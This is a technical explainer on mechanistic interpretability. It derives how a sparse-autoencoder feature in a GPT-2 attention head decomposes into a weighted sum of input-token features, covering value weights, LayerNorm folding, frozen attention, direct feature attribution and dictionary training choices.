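# Writing a Language Model Feature as a Weighted Sum of Input Token Features

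## Features, activations and the parts of a transformer

A language model such as GPT-2 reads text and computes a probability for every possible next word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which have no evident meaning on their own. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how the model computes them. A common approach describes each hidden state as a small set of features. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that is active on few words and often has a meaning a person can name, such as "Canadian city". Each layer of the model computes new features from the features it receives. Researchers can use algebra to write the strength of a new feature as a weighted sum, with one term for every feature on every word that the layer used.

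*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the pattern "Vancouver ... speaks", which raises the activation of an "English" feature. In the text "My cousin from Vancouver speaks", for example, a feature that makes "English" a more likely continuation might become active at the last word. We want to know which features on which earlier tokens made it active, and how much each contributed. Presumably "Vancouver" contributed most, but the word has several properties (a city, in Canada, a proper name), and "cousin" or "from" may have slightly raised or lowered the activation. A sum with one term per feature and token can separate these contributions, provided it is built from the right pieces, while a collection of texts on which the feature is active cannot.

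### The residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, which may have around 50,000 entries. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that Friedman and colleagues study, each embedding has 768 numbers. Processing starts with the embedding of the token at each position in the text, to which GPT-2 adds a vector that encodes the position.

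The model then applies a series of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Both kinds of layer compute a vector for every position and add it to what is already there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the result as a running sum:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = \text{embedding}$$

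Here $r^{(i)}$ is the hidden state at one position after block $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention layer, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. Since layers only add to the stream, a later layer can remove something only by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components do this.

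The additive form makes decomposition possible, because any linear measurement of the stream, such as its dot product with a fixed vector, equals the sum of the same measurement taken on each part. Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling the stream before it enters each layer. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, arguing that one can merge it into the neighbouring weights up to a scale that varies with the input.

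### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads, and each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices. The hidden state that the head reads at position $i$ is $x_i$. For a destination token at position $t$ and the source tokens at positions $i \le t$, the head computes the following.

1. It multiplies the destination's hidden state by the query matrix and each source's hidden state by the key matrix. The dot product of the two results is the attention score, $s_{t,i} = (W_Q x_t) \cdot (W_K x_i)$.
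2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1: $a_{t,i} = \exp(s_{t,i}) / \sum_{i' \le t} \exp(s_{t,i'})$.
3. The value matrix turns each source's hidden state into a value vector, and the head averages these with the attention weights: $y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} W_V x_i$.
4. The output matrix $W_O$ maps $y_t$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result at position $t$.

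As an invented example, suppose the destination is "speaks" in "My cousin from Vancouver speaks", and that "Vancouver" scores 3 while the other four tokens, including "speaks" itself, score 0. The softmax then gives "Vancouver" an attention weight of 0.83 and each of the others 0.04. If "cousin" also scored 3, the weight on "Vancouver" would drop to 0.47, even though the score for "Vancouver" had not changed.

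For fixed attention weights, the head's output is a linear function of the hidden states at the source tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what the head copies and how it affects the destination. They also show that the outputs of a layer's heads add up. The usual description joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix, but this gives the same answer as running each head by itself and summing, so a researcher can analyze one head at a time.

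An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. One matrix maps the hidden state to a wider vector, typically four times as wide, a nonlinear function is applied to each entry, and another matrix maps the result back to the original width. The entries of the wide vector are the layer's neurons. Because of the nonlinear function, a neuron's output generally can't be calculated by applying the function to each input separately and adding the results. For example, ReLU, a simple nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs of 2 and −3 add up to −1, for which ReLU gives 0, but applying ReLU to each input before adding gives 2. Transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for whole MLP layers, are one way to address this problem.

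### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpretability work in 2022 and 2023 began with neurons, the obvious units for such a sum. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts how OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We would therefore learn very little from knowing that this neuron contributed 0.4 to some other quantity.

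The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap and interfere with the rest. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the network gains from superposition only if each feature is rarely active.

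Bricken and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on superposition. They consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with the mixed meaning.

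Arora and colleagues dispute the view that neurons are a poor starting point. They looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough, a set as small as the one found with SAE features. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they were made on the output of the MLP layer, after the last matrix, where the sets were about 100 times larger.

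This seriously challenges the habit of dismissing neurons, though a small set of neurons can control a behaviour without each of them having one meaning. It also applies less to attention. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives the individual coordinates a special status. Attention heads read the residual stream, which has no special coordinates. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues found the stream's coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions. Breaking up what a head reads therefore requires some other set of directions.

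### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies such a set. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a large sample of hidden states from a model whose own weights stay as they are. For a hidden state $x$, its encoder computes one number per feature:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

The vector $e_j$ is the encoder vector of feature $j$, $c_j$ is a constant, and $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state, and whatever it misses is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$:

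$$x = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ and $b$ is a bias that is the same for every token. Some versions subtract $b$ from $x$ before encoding, which only changes the constant $c_j$. Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the activations, $\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j f_j(x)$. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Decoder vectors usually have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

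Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors, because the encoder vector reads from the stream and the decoder vector writes to it. Cunningham and colleagues had used a single vector for both jobs. In a weighted sum, an input feature (one that the layer reads) enters through its decoder vector, which is the piece it contributes to $x_i$, while an output feature (one found in what the layer computes) enters through its encoder vector, which measures how much of the feature is present. The measured value before the ReLU, called the pre-activation, is a dot product plus a constant, so it splits exactly into parts whenever the vector being measured does.

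An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned, and it usually contains many more features than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Friedman and colleagues took their input features from an existing dictionary for GPT-2 small's residual stream, which has 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension.

Friedman and colleagues drop the reconstruction error from their equations because their analysis does not depend on it, but the error need not be small. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's hidden states in Pythia-70M, a very small model, with their SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, and this increase means the reconstructions lost a good deal of the information the model used.

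### Two meanings of "input token feature"

The phrase "input token feature" can mean two things, and confusing them can lead readers to misread a sum. It may refer to a feature of the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs, so "Vancouver" has the same features in "my cousin from Vancouver" as in "Captain George Vancouver". Or it may refer to a feature of the hidden state at the token's position, where earlier attention layers may already have copied information from other words. After "Captain George", for example, the hidden state at "Vancouver" could well carry a feature for surnames. The sum over a layer's inputs uses hidden-state features, so a large term at the position of "Vancouver" shows that the head used information stored there, but that information may have come from other words.

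In the first layer the two meanings nearly coincide, because no attention layer has moved information between tokens yet. Friedman and colleagues rely on this when they translate first-layer features directly into words. The match is imperfect because some features track a position in the text rather than a word. For one first-layer feature of GPT-2 small, the destination-side features that most strongly direct attention to the word "Both" include two of these position features, labeled pos69 and pos81.

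How far the meanings diverge in deeper layers depends on how one measures it. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, fed GPT-2 small single tokens with no surrounding text. At layer 8 of 12, 76% of the features in a widely used SAE activated on at least one such token. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features in these SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

Liu and Deng tested features without using any text. They took the dot product of each feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, then checked whether the top-scoring tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama-3.1-8B, a large number of features pass this test in the earliest layers, but almost none do after the first third of the model.

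The two tests measure different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Dooms and Wilhelm examined the token after eight layers had transformed it, whereas Liu and Deng compared features with the raw embedding. A feature can track the current word but fail the raw-embedding test if the model has re-encoded that word in other directions. It can also pass the test without tracking the current word. For example, in Google's Gemma 2 models the pass rate rises again towards the last layers, probably because these models use the same vectors for input tokens and for predictions, so a late feature that promotes a word also resembles that word's embedding.

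Some recent evidence suggests that features remain tied to wording in larger models. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 features at random from an ordinary SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. Only 17.2% tracked a stable concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could account for. The rest included both word detectors and features with no consistent concept of any kind.

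Dooms and Wilhelm build the distinction into the dictionary by adding a lookup table to the decoder, with one stored vector per vocabulary token. The reconstruction is then the token's own vector plus the active features. The features no longer have to reconstruct the word, and fewer than 5% of them respond to any single token shown alone. This is attractive for a sum over input features because it would give the word and its context separate terms.

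### From token sums to feature sums

Researchers used the weighted sum before they applied it to features. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They multiplied out the matrices of the one-layer model to get two tables for each head, one showing which tokens attend to which and the other showing how an attended token changes the prediction. Together, the tables give three-token patterns such as "Israel ... K" followed by "nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

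"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also introduced a technique that a lot of later work depends on. It runs the model once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights held fixed, which makes the model's output scores a linear function of the tokens. This is already a sum of contributions, but its terms are tokens, and each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The split into two tables also limits the model, because a head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote "keep ... in bay".

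Elhage and colleagues reported much less success applying the approach to MLP layers. The SAEs of 2023 provided units at any depth in the model, and Cunningham and colleagues studied which features in one layer activate a given feature in the next. For a feature that predicts closing parentheses, they chose 20 texts on which it was strongly active, removed the previous layer's features one at a time, and ranked them by how much the target feature's activation fell. This method measures real effects, but it requires a new run for every candidate feature, and the separate drops need not add up to the target feature's activation.

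In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, much larger models than those used the year before, and several groups began to compute contributions between features algebraically. According to Friedman and colleagues, these groups took each prompt's attention weights as given. They could show that "Vancouver" contributed through a certain head, but not why that head attended to it. Friedman and colleagues expand the attention scores into features as well, and look for descriptions that hold across all texts. They tested this only on GPT-2 small, which was six years old when their paper appeared.

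## Deriving the weighted sum for one attention head

A few lines of algebra turn an output feature's pre-activation into a sum over input features. Friedman and colleagues give a short version of this sum that is enough for comparing features. It usually doesn't reproduce a real activation in GPT-2, because it omits the biases, the reconstruction error and the model's layer normalisation.

### From the head's output to a sum over features

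Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE, with 2,048 features, on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. Each SAE takes in the vector $y_t$ that the head computes before its output matrix. With 12 heads per layer, $y_t$ has 768 / 12 = 64 numbers, and so does the encoder vector $u$ of an output feature. If $c$ is the feature's constant, its pre-activation at the destination token is

$$h_t = u \cdot y_t + c$$

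and its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_t)$. (The background section of the paper uses $u_j$ for an output feature's decoder vector, but in the main equation $u$ is the encoder vector.)

Substituting the head's attention-weighted average, $y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} W_V x_i$, gives one term per source token:

$$h_t = c + \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\; u \cdot (W_V x_i)$$

Next, we move the value matrix to the other side of the dot product using $u \cdot (W_V x_i) = (W_V^\top u) \cdot x_i$. The vector $W_V^\top u$ has 768 numbers, like the hidden states, and is the same for every text. It is the direction in the residual stream that raises the output feature when the head attends to a token.

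Now substitute the SAE expansion of each hidden state, $x_i = b + \sum_j f_j(x_i)\, d_j + \varepsilon(x_i)$:

$$h_t = c + \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \Big[\, b \cdot W_V^\top u + \sum_j f_j(x_i)\; d_j \cdot W_V^\top u + \varepsilon(x_i) \cdot W_V^\top u \Big]$$

The part that comes from the SAE's bias $b$ is the same for every source token. Since the attention weights add up to 1, it leaves the sum as a single constant, however the head spreads its attention. Collecting terms gives the full identity:

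$$h_t = \underbrace{\sum_{i \le t} \sum_j a_{t,i}\, f_j(x_i)\, v_j}_{\text{features}} \;+\; \underbrace{c + b \cdot W_V^\top u}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\; \varepsilon(x_i) \cdot W_V^\top u}_{\text{error}}$$

$$v_j = d_j \cdot W_V^\top u$$

The number $v_j$ is the value weight of input feature $j$ for this output feature. Friedman and colleagues call it the value-score. It depends only on the weights of the model and the two SAEs, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text. It is how much one unit of the input feature would change the pre-activation if the head put all its attention on that token. The term $a_{t,i}\, f_j(x_i)\, v_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$ on token $i$. The attention weight and the activation are never negative, so the value weight determines the sign of the contribution.

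The published equation has only the feature part inside the ReLU. That is enough to rank input features by value weight, since $v_j$ does not depend on the biases or the error. Predicting whether the output feature is active also requires the biases and the error. For example, a bias of −0.2 keeps the output feature inactive whenever the other two parts sum to less than 0.2.

With 24,576 input features and the 64-token texts that Friedman and colleagues use, the double sum has about 1.6 million possible terms for the last token, but nearly all of them are zero.

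### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and a text with three tokens: a start-of-text marker, "Vancouver" and "speaks". The destination is "speaks", and the output feature is again the "English" feature.

| Source token | Attention weight | Input feature | Activation | Value weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.6 | city | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Vancouver | 0.6 | Canada | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
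| speaks | 0.1 | verb | 3.0 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| start marker | 0.3 | none with an effect | – | – | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.005. Adding the bias of −0.2 and the error of 0.03 gives a pre-activation of 0.835. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the activation is also 0.835.

The start marker receives three times as much attention as "speaks" but contributes nothing, so attention weight alone is a poor measure of a token's contribution. The city and Canada features are on the same token, so they have the same attention weight. The city feature contributes more because its activation is twice as large and its value weight is slightly higher.

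The two features on "Vancouver" together supply 1.02, or 122% of the final activation. Shares above 100% are normal when other terms are negative, and they can be much larger in real models. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a GPT-2 feature that is active inside square brackets, in texts such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A single opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of its activation at the token "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". The share is so large at "3" because the inner bracket has closed by then, and a closing-bracket feature lowers the sum. The large positive and negative terms largely cancel, leaving a small activation. Reporting only the largest term as a percentage would be misleading in such a case.

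The identity holds exactly for the pre-activation with any dictionary, because the error is defined as everything the dictionary misses. Even a dictionary of random directions would give the correct total, though most of it would probably come from the error part. An exact total is therefore no evidence that the features are meaningful. How the total divides into terms also depends on the dictionary. If another SAE had a single "Canadian city" feature instead of separate city and Canada features, the table might show one term of 1.02, even though the model's computation would be the same.

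### Value weights across a whole head

The value weights for one head form a table with one row per input feature and one column per output feature. In Friedman and colleagues' setup, this table has 24,576 × 2,048 entries, or about 50 million. It describes what the head would write for any feature it attends to, on any text.

In one of their published examples, an output feature in the first layer is active on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". The input features for "If" and "Both" have value weights of 0.139 and 0.108 for it. Another output feature is active in texts about cars, with value weights of 0.145 for "vehicle", 0.139 for "vehicles" and 0.096 for "truck". These weights span a narrow range, so the largest contribution on a given text may well come from the input feature with the strongest activation or the most attention.

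Chris Olah describes such tables in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), in a note that restates the 2021 framework for transformer circuits in terms of features. In that framework, a head's output and value matrices form the OV circuit, and its query and key matrices form the QK circuit. The table of value weights describes the OV circuit in terms of features.

Olah expects different kinds of heads to have recognisable OV patterns. A copying head would turn a feature X into "say(X)", a feature that makes the model output something that triggers X. A previous-token head would turn X into "prev(X)", meaning that X was present on the previous token. An induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, would have the same OV pattern as a copying head but attend to different positions.

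With rows and columns in matching order, a copying head's large entries should lie along a diagonal. Elhage and colleagues had no features in 2021, so they multiplied the embedding, the OV matrices and the output vocabulary matrix together and looked for positive eigenvalues. These indicate groups of tokens that raise their own scores. Olah explains that this worked because token embeddings resemble very simple early features, and the vectors used to score next tokens resemble "say(X)" features. The note presents these patterns as expectations and reports no measurements of them. Anthropic asks readers to treat its updates like preliminary thoughts a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

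### Adding LayerNorm

In GPT-2 the head does not read the hidden state $x_i$ directly. LayerNorm, GPT-2's version of layer normalisation, first subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$, multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned bias:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x_i) = \gamma \odot \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x_i)}{\sigma_i} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ holds the gains, $\beta$ holds the biases, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, $P$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ is the only nonlinear step, because $\sigma_i$ depends on the hidden state.

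Everything else can go into the neighbouring weights. Let $\tilde W_V = W_V\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, P$ be the folded value matrix. The head also adds a value bias $b_V$, so the vector it averages for source token $i$ is

$$W_V\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i) + b_V = \frac{1}{\sigma_i} \tilde W_V x_i + (W_V \beta + b_V)$$

Repeating the derivation with this expression gives the version that applies to GPT-2:

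$$h_t = \sum_{i \le t} \sum_j a_{t,i}\, \frac{f_j(x_i)}{\sigma_i}\, \tilde v_j + B_t + E_t, \qquad \tilde v_j = d_j \cdot \tilde W_V^\top u$$

The bias $B_t$ is the sum of the output feature's constant $c$, the term $u \cdot (W_V \beta + b_V)$, and the contribution from the input SAE's bias. This last contribution is now multiplied by $a_{t,i} / \sigma_i$ at each token, so it is no longer exactly constant. $E_t$ is the error term, with the same factor. Treating $f_j(x_i) / \sigma_i$ as the input activation keeps the three-factor form of a contribution, and the example above can be read this way.

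Friedman and colleagues' equation multiplies $x_i$ by $W_V$ without normalising it first. Applying the equation to GPT-2 requires reading $W_V$ as the folded matrix and supplying $\sigma_i$ separately. Leaving out the gains changes the value weights and can reorder them, whereas leaving out $\sigma_i$ rescales every feature on a token by the same factor. This preserves the ranking of features within that token but may change comparisons between tokens.

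*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives the same decomposition with LayerNorm included and the features, the error and the SAE bias inside it. This version is safer to start from when writing code.

Researchers rarely need to do the folding by hand. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) notes that TransformerLens, an interpretability library, does it automatically when it loads a model. The documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* also lists an option that moves value biases into the attention layer's output bias. This leaves the layer's final output unchanged but shifts $y_t$ by a constant. An SAE trained on $y_t$ without the option would compute wrong activations if the option were on during analysis, so the weights need the same processing in both.

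Liu and Deng instead apply the normalisation to each decoder vector separately, as if that feature were the only thing in the hidden state, so that they don't have to run any text. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. To see whether it distorts their results, they scored features on 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B with and without normalisation. Average rank correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 for queries and from 0.88 to 0.98 for keys, so normalising this way changes the order of the features only slightly. However, neither method uses the real $\sigma_i$, and the check covers only queries and keys, so it offers limited reassurance about value weights.

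### What is frozen, and what that hides

The model computes the attention weights $a_{t,i}$ and the scales $\sigma_i$ from the hidden states, so changing one of the input features in the sum would generally change them too. The usual solution, called freezing, is to hold both at the values recorded on a given text, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention weights. Freezing leaves the model's computation on that text unchanged, so the terms still add up exactly to the pre-activation.

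Kissane and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators constant. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does the same when computing contributions between features across a whole model. It defines the weight between two features as the derivative of the later feature's pre-activation with respect to the earlier feature's activation, with those quantities held constant. The contribution is this derivative times the earlier feature's activation. For a single head, the derivative is $a_{t,i}\, \tilde v_j / \sigma_i$, so the two methods agree. An ordinary derivative, which lets attention vary, would give a different number, and the contributions would no longer add up exactly.

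Because the attention weights are frozen, a feature's contribution may not predict the effect of removing that feature. If the city feature were removed from "Vancouver" in the invented example, the frozen sum would fall by 0.72 to 0.115, leaving the output feature weakly active. But the head may attend to "Vancouver" partly because of the city feature. If removing it cut that attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2, with the start marker taking up the difference, the Canada feature's contribution would drop from 0.30 to 0.10. The error would drop from 0.03 to 0.01 if all of it came from "Vancouver". The pre-activation would then be 0.10 − 0.015 − 0.2 + 0.01 = −0.105, and the output feature would switch off.

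Friedman and colleagues found a real example of this. One first-layer output feature is active on "com" at the end of web addresses, and the characters "://" earlier in the address have a value weight of 0.119 for it. The word "twitter" has a value weight of −0.007, so it contributes almost nothing to a frozen sum. But "twitter" suppresses the feature by drawing the head's attention away from "://". A reader who looked only at the contributions would probably dismiss "twitter" as unimportant.

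Ameisen and colleagues suspect a similar gap in one of their examples, where a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in their graph. They hypothesise that it mainly affects where heads attend, which their method does not explain.

Freezing the LayerNorm scale also hides how $\sigma_i$ changes with the hidden state. If every part of the hidden state at "Vancouver" doubled, $\sigma_i$ would also double, and the head would read almost the same vector as before. With the scale frozen, the weighted sum would give contributions twice as large.

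Freezing the LayerNorm scale seems to be a smaller problem than freezing attention, though the evidence is indirect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes a way to fine-tune GPT-2 models so that LayerNorm's standard deviation becomes a constant, which leaves no scale to freeze. The paper also reports that attribution patching, a fast method that uses derivatives to estimate the effect of changing an activation, did not improve in the models without LayerNorm. This surprised the researchers. It suggests that LayerNorm was not the main source of the method's inaccuracy, and it may not be the main source of error in frozen sums either.

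### Direct feature attribution

Often nobody needs the sum in full detail. Kissane and colleagues introduced direct feature attribution (DFA), which groups its terms by head or by source token. Their SAEs differ from Friedman and colleagues' in one respect: they train one SAE for the whole layer, on the outputs of all 12 heads joined into a single vector. An output feature can then depend on several heads at once. Its encoder vector has 768 numbers, which divide into 12 slices $u^h$ of 64, one for each head $h$. The pre-activation is a sum over heads:

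$$h_t = c + \sum_h u^h \cdot y_t^h$$

Each term $u^h \cdot y_t^h$ is the DFA of one head. Grouping by source token instead, and leaving LayerNorm out of the notation again, gives

$$\mathrm{DFA}_i = \sum_h a_{t,i}^h\; u^h \cdot (W_V^h x_i)$$

Substituting the input features into either formula gives the detailed sum, with a term $a_{t,i}^h\, f_j(x_i)\, v_j^h$ for every head, token and feature. DFA by head adds these terms up over tokens and features, while DFA by source token adds them up over heads and features. Both DFA versions use the whole hidden state, so they also include the error and the input SAE's bias, and a researcher can compute both versions before choosing an input dictionary.

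In the invented example, suppose we assign the whole bias to the constant $c$ and the whole error to "Vancouver". The DFA of "Vancouver" is then 0.72 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 1.05, that of "speaks" is −0.015 and that of the start marker is 0. These three values and the bias of −0.2 add up to 0.835, as before.

A real example from Kissane and colleagues uses the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" and an output feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, measured at the final token. The source token "is" contributes 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" 0.11, while the start marker contributes −0.27. The other six tokens each contribute between −0.05 and 0, and the total before the bias is added is 0.56.

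Of the 0.52 contributed at "is", 0.13 is reconstruction error, which is more than any single input feature contributes. The strongest feature contributes 0.07, and the nine listed features contribute 0.36 in total. A quarter of the most important token's contribution is therefore not described by features. Friedman and colleagues' equation would omit this quarter without any sign that it was missing, so it is worth computing the error term even when the analysis doesn't seem to need it.

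Kissane and colleagues traced one of the features at "is" further back and found that earlier layers had moved information about "Dave" there, so the strong contribution from "is" also doesn't mean that the word itself mattered.

DFA by source token helps show what a feature represents. For one feature in layer 3, the highest activations are on repeated words, such as the second "Flores" in an article. DFA traces the activation to the earlier copy of each word, which almost always comes straight after "and" or "or", as in "and Flores drove to". The feature seems to mark a repeated word that previously followed one of these conjunctions. This pattern would be hard to spot from the position where the feature is active alone.

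Coarser groupings can hide terms that cancel. A token with a DFA of zero may carry no relevant features, or it may carry two features with contributions of 0.5 and −0.5. The same goes for heads. It is sensible to use DFA to find the tokens that matter and then split those into features, but the first step can miss a token whose terms cancel.

### Other ways to read the output feature

Kissane and colleagues also measure how much each head is involved in a feature without running the model on any text. They cut the feature's decoder vector into 12 slices, one per head, and compare the slices' lengths. For a layer-2 feature that responds to words following "Dave", the three largest shares are 18%, 17% and 14%. These shares describe how the SAE reconstructs the heads' outputs, not how much each head contributes to the feature's pre-activation. They still suggest that some features are spread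 across several heads, and an SAE trained on a single head could capture only part of such a feature.

Ge and colleagues place their SAE after the output matrix, where the results of all heads have been summed. The same formulas apply if we set $u^h = (W_O^h)^\top e$, where $e$ is the feature's encoder vector, so the value weight becomes $d_j \cdot (W_V^h)^\top (W_O^h)^\top e$. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features in either place, and chose the position before the matrix because it keeps the heads' outputs separate.

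Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) make a more consequential choice in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They use SAEs that describe the residual stream at each layer, and they measure how much each head carries from a source feature to a target feature in the next layer. They use the target's decoder vector instead of the encoder vector used in the derivation above, and they multiply the result by the target's activation. They regard an SAE's encoder as only a tool for finding activations, with no role in the model's own computation.

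Using the decoder vector instead of the encoder vector has some merit, since the original model contains no SAE encoder. But the terms then measure how much a head writes along the feature's own direction, and they no longer add up to the feature's pre-activation. The difference between the two measures depends on the angle between the vectors. Liu and Deng report an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between encoder and decoder vectors in the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, where 1 would mean identical directions. The average drops to about 0.55 in early layers, and it is well below the Gemma values throughout Llama-3.1-8B.

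## Choosing and training the feature dictionaries

The weighted sum needs an input dictionary for the hidden states that the layer reads and an output dictionary for the layer's output. The choice of dictionaries affects whether a person can understand the terms and how much of the total is left as error. The input dictionary also largely determines the number of terms. For example, if 60 input features are active on each of 64 tokens, the sum for a single output feature can have 3,840 nonzero terms. The output dictionary determines how many such sums there are to explain.

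### One head or a whole layer

An output dictionary can cover one head, as in Friedman and colleagues' work, or all the heads of a layer joined together, as in Kissane and colleagues' work. A dictionary for one head gives a simpler sum because each output feature depends on a single attention pattern. In a joint dictionary for GPT-2 small, each source token has 12 attention weights, one per head, and explaining a feature requires explaining each weight that matters.

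The argument for the joint dictionary depends on attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model packs several attention behaviours into one head and spreads single behaviours over several heads. Packing seems to be common. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. One head in layer 10, for instance, both copies digits and completes web addresses. Packing is a minor problem for a single-head SAE, which can give each behaviour its own features. Spreading is more serious because the SAE receives only one head's share of the behaviour.

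Two experiments suggest that spreading is common too. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe preliminary work at Anthropic on multitoken transcoders, a type of dictionary explained below. When they tied each feature to a single head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked worse on inspection. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained thousands of very simple heads to imitate the attention layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and traced each one back to the original heads. For about half of them, a single original head accounted for more than 90% of the output. About a quarter needed two original heads, and the rest needed three or more. (The main text of the paper puts the share spread over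 several heads at about 25%, but the detailed analysis in its appendix gives about half.)

Both experiments study a trained imitation of attention, which may divide the work differently from the original model. Their results still agree, and a joint dictionary is the safer choice for finding out what a layer computes. A single-head dictionary is useful for describing one head with short rules, though some of its features may be fragments.

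Training one SAE across several layers may work better than training one per layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 in an 18-layer model, first separately and then together. The combined SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones to reach the same error.

### Before or after the output matrix

Kissane and colleagues expect an SAE to find the same features before and after the output matrix $W_O$. This is plausible as an approximation because $W_O$ is linear, but the two dictionaries need not match exactly. SAE training minimises squared error, and $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the same mistake can increase the loss more on one side than on the other.

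For a single head, training the SAE before the matrix also takes less compute, since the SAE handles 64 numbers instead of 768. If the SAE is trained after the matrix, though, its decoder vectors are directions in the residual stream, so a researcher can compare them directly with the features that later layers read.

### Two training recipes

Friedman and colleagues train their 144 single-head SAEs on 2 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, split into 64-token sequences that each come from a single document. They use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0012 and batches of 4,096. Some features stop activating during training, and these "dead" features waste capacity, so Friedman and colleagues reset every feature that has been inactive for the last 12,500 steps at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. If a batch holds 4,096 token positions, training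 lasts about 490,000 steps, and the last reset happens about a fifth of the way through.

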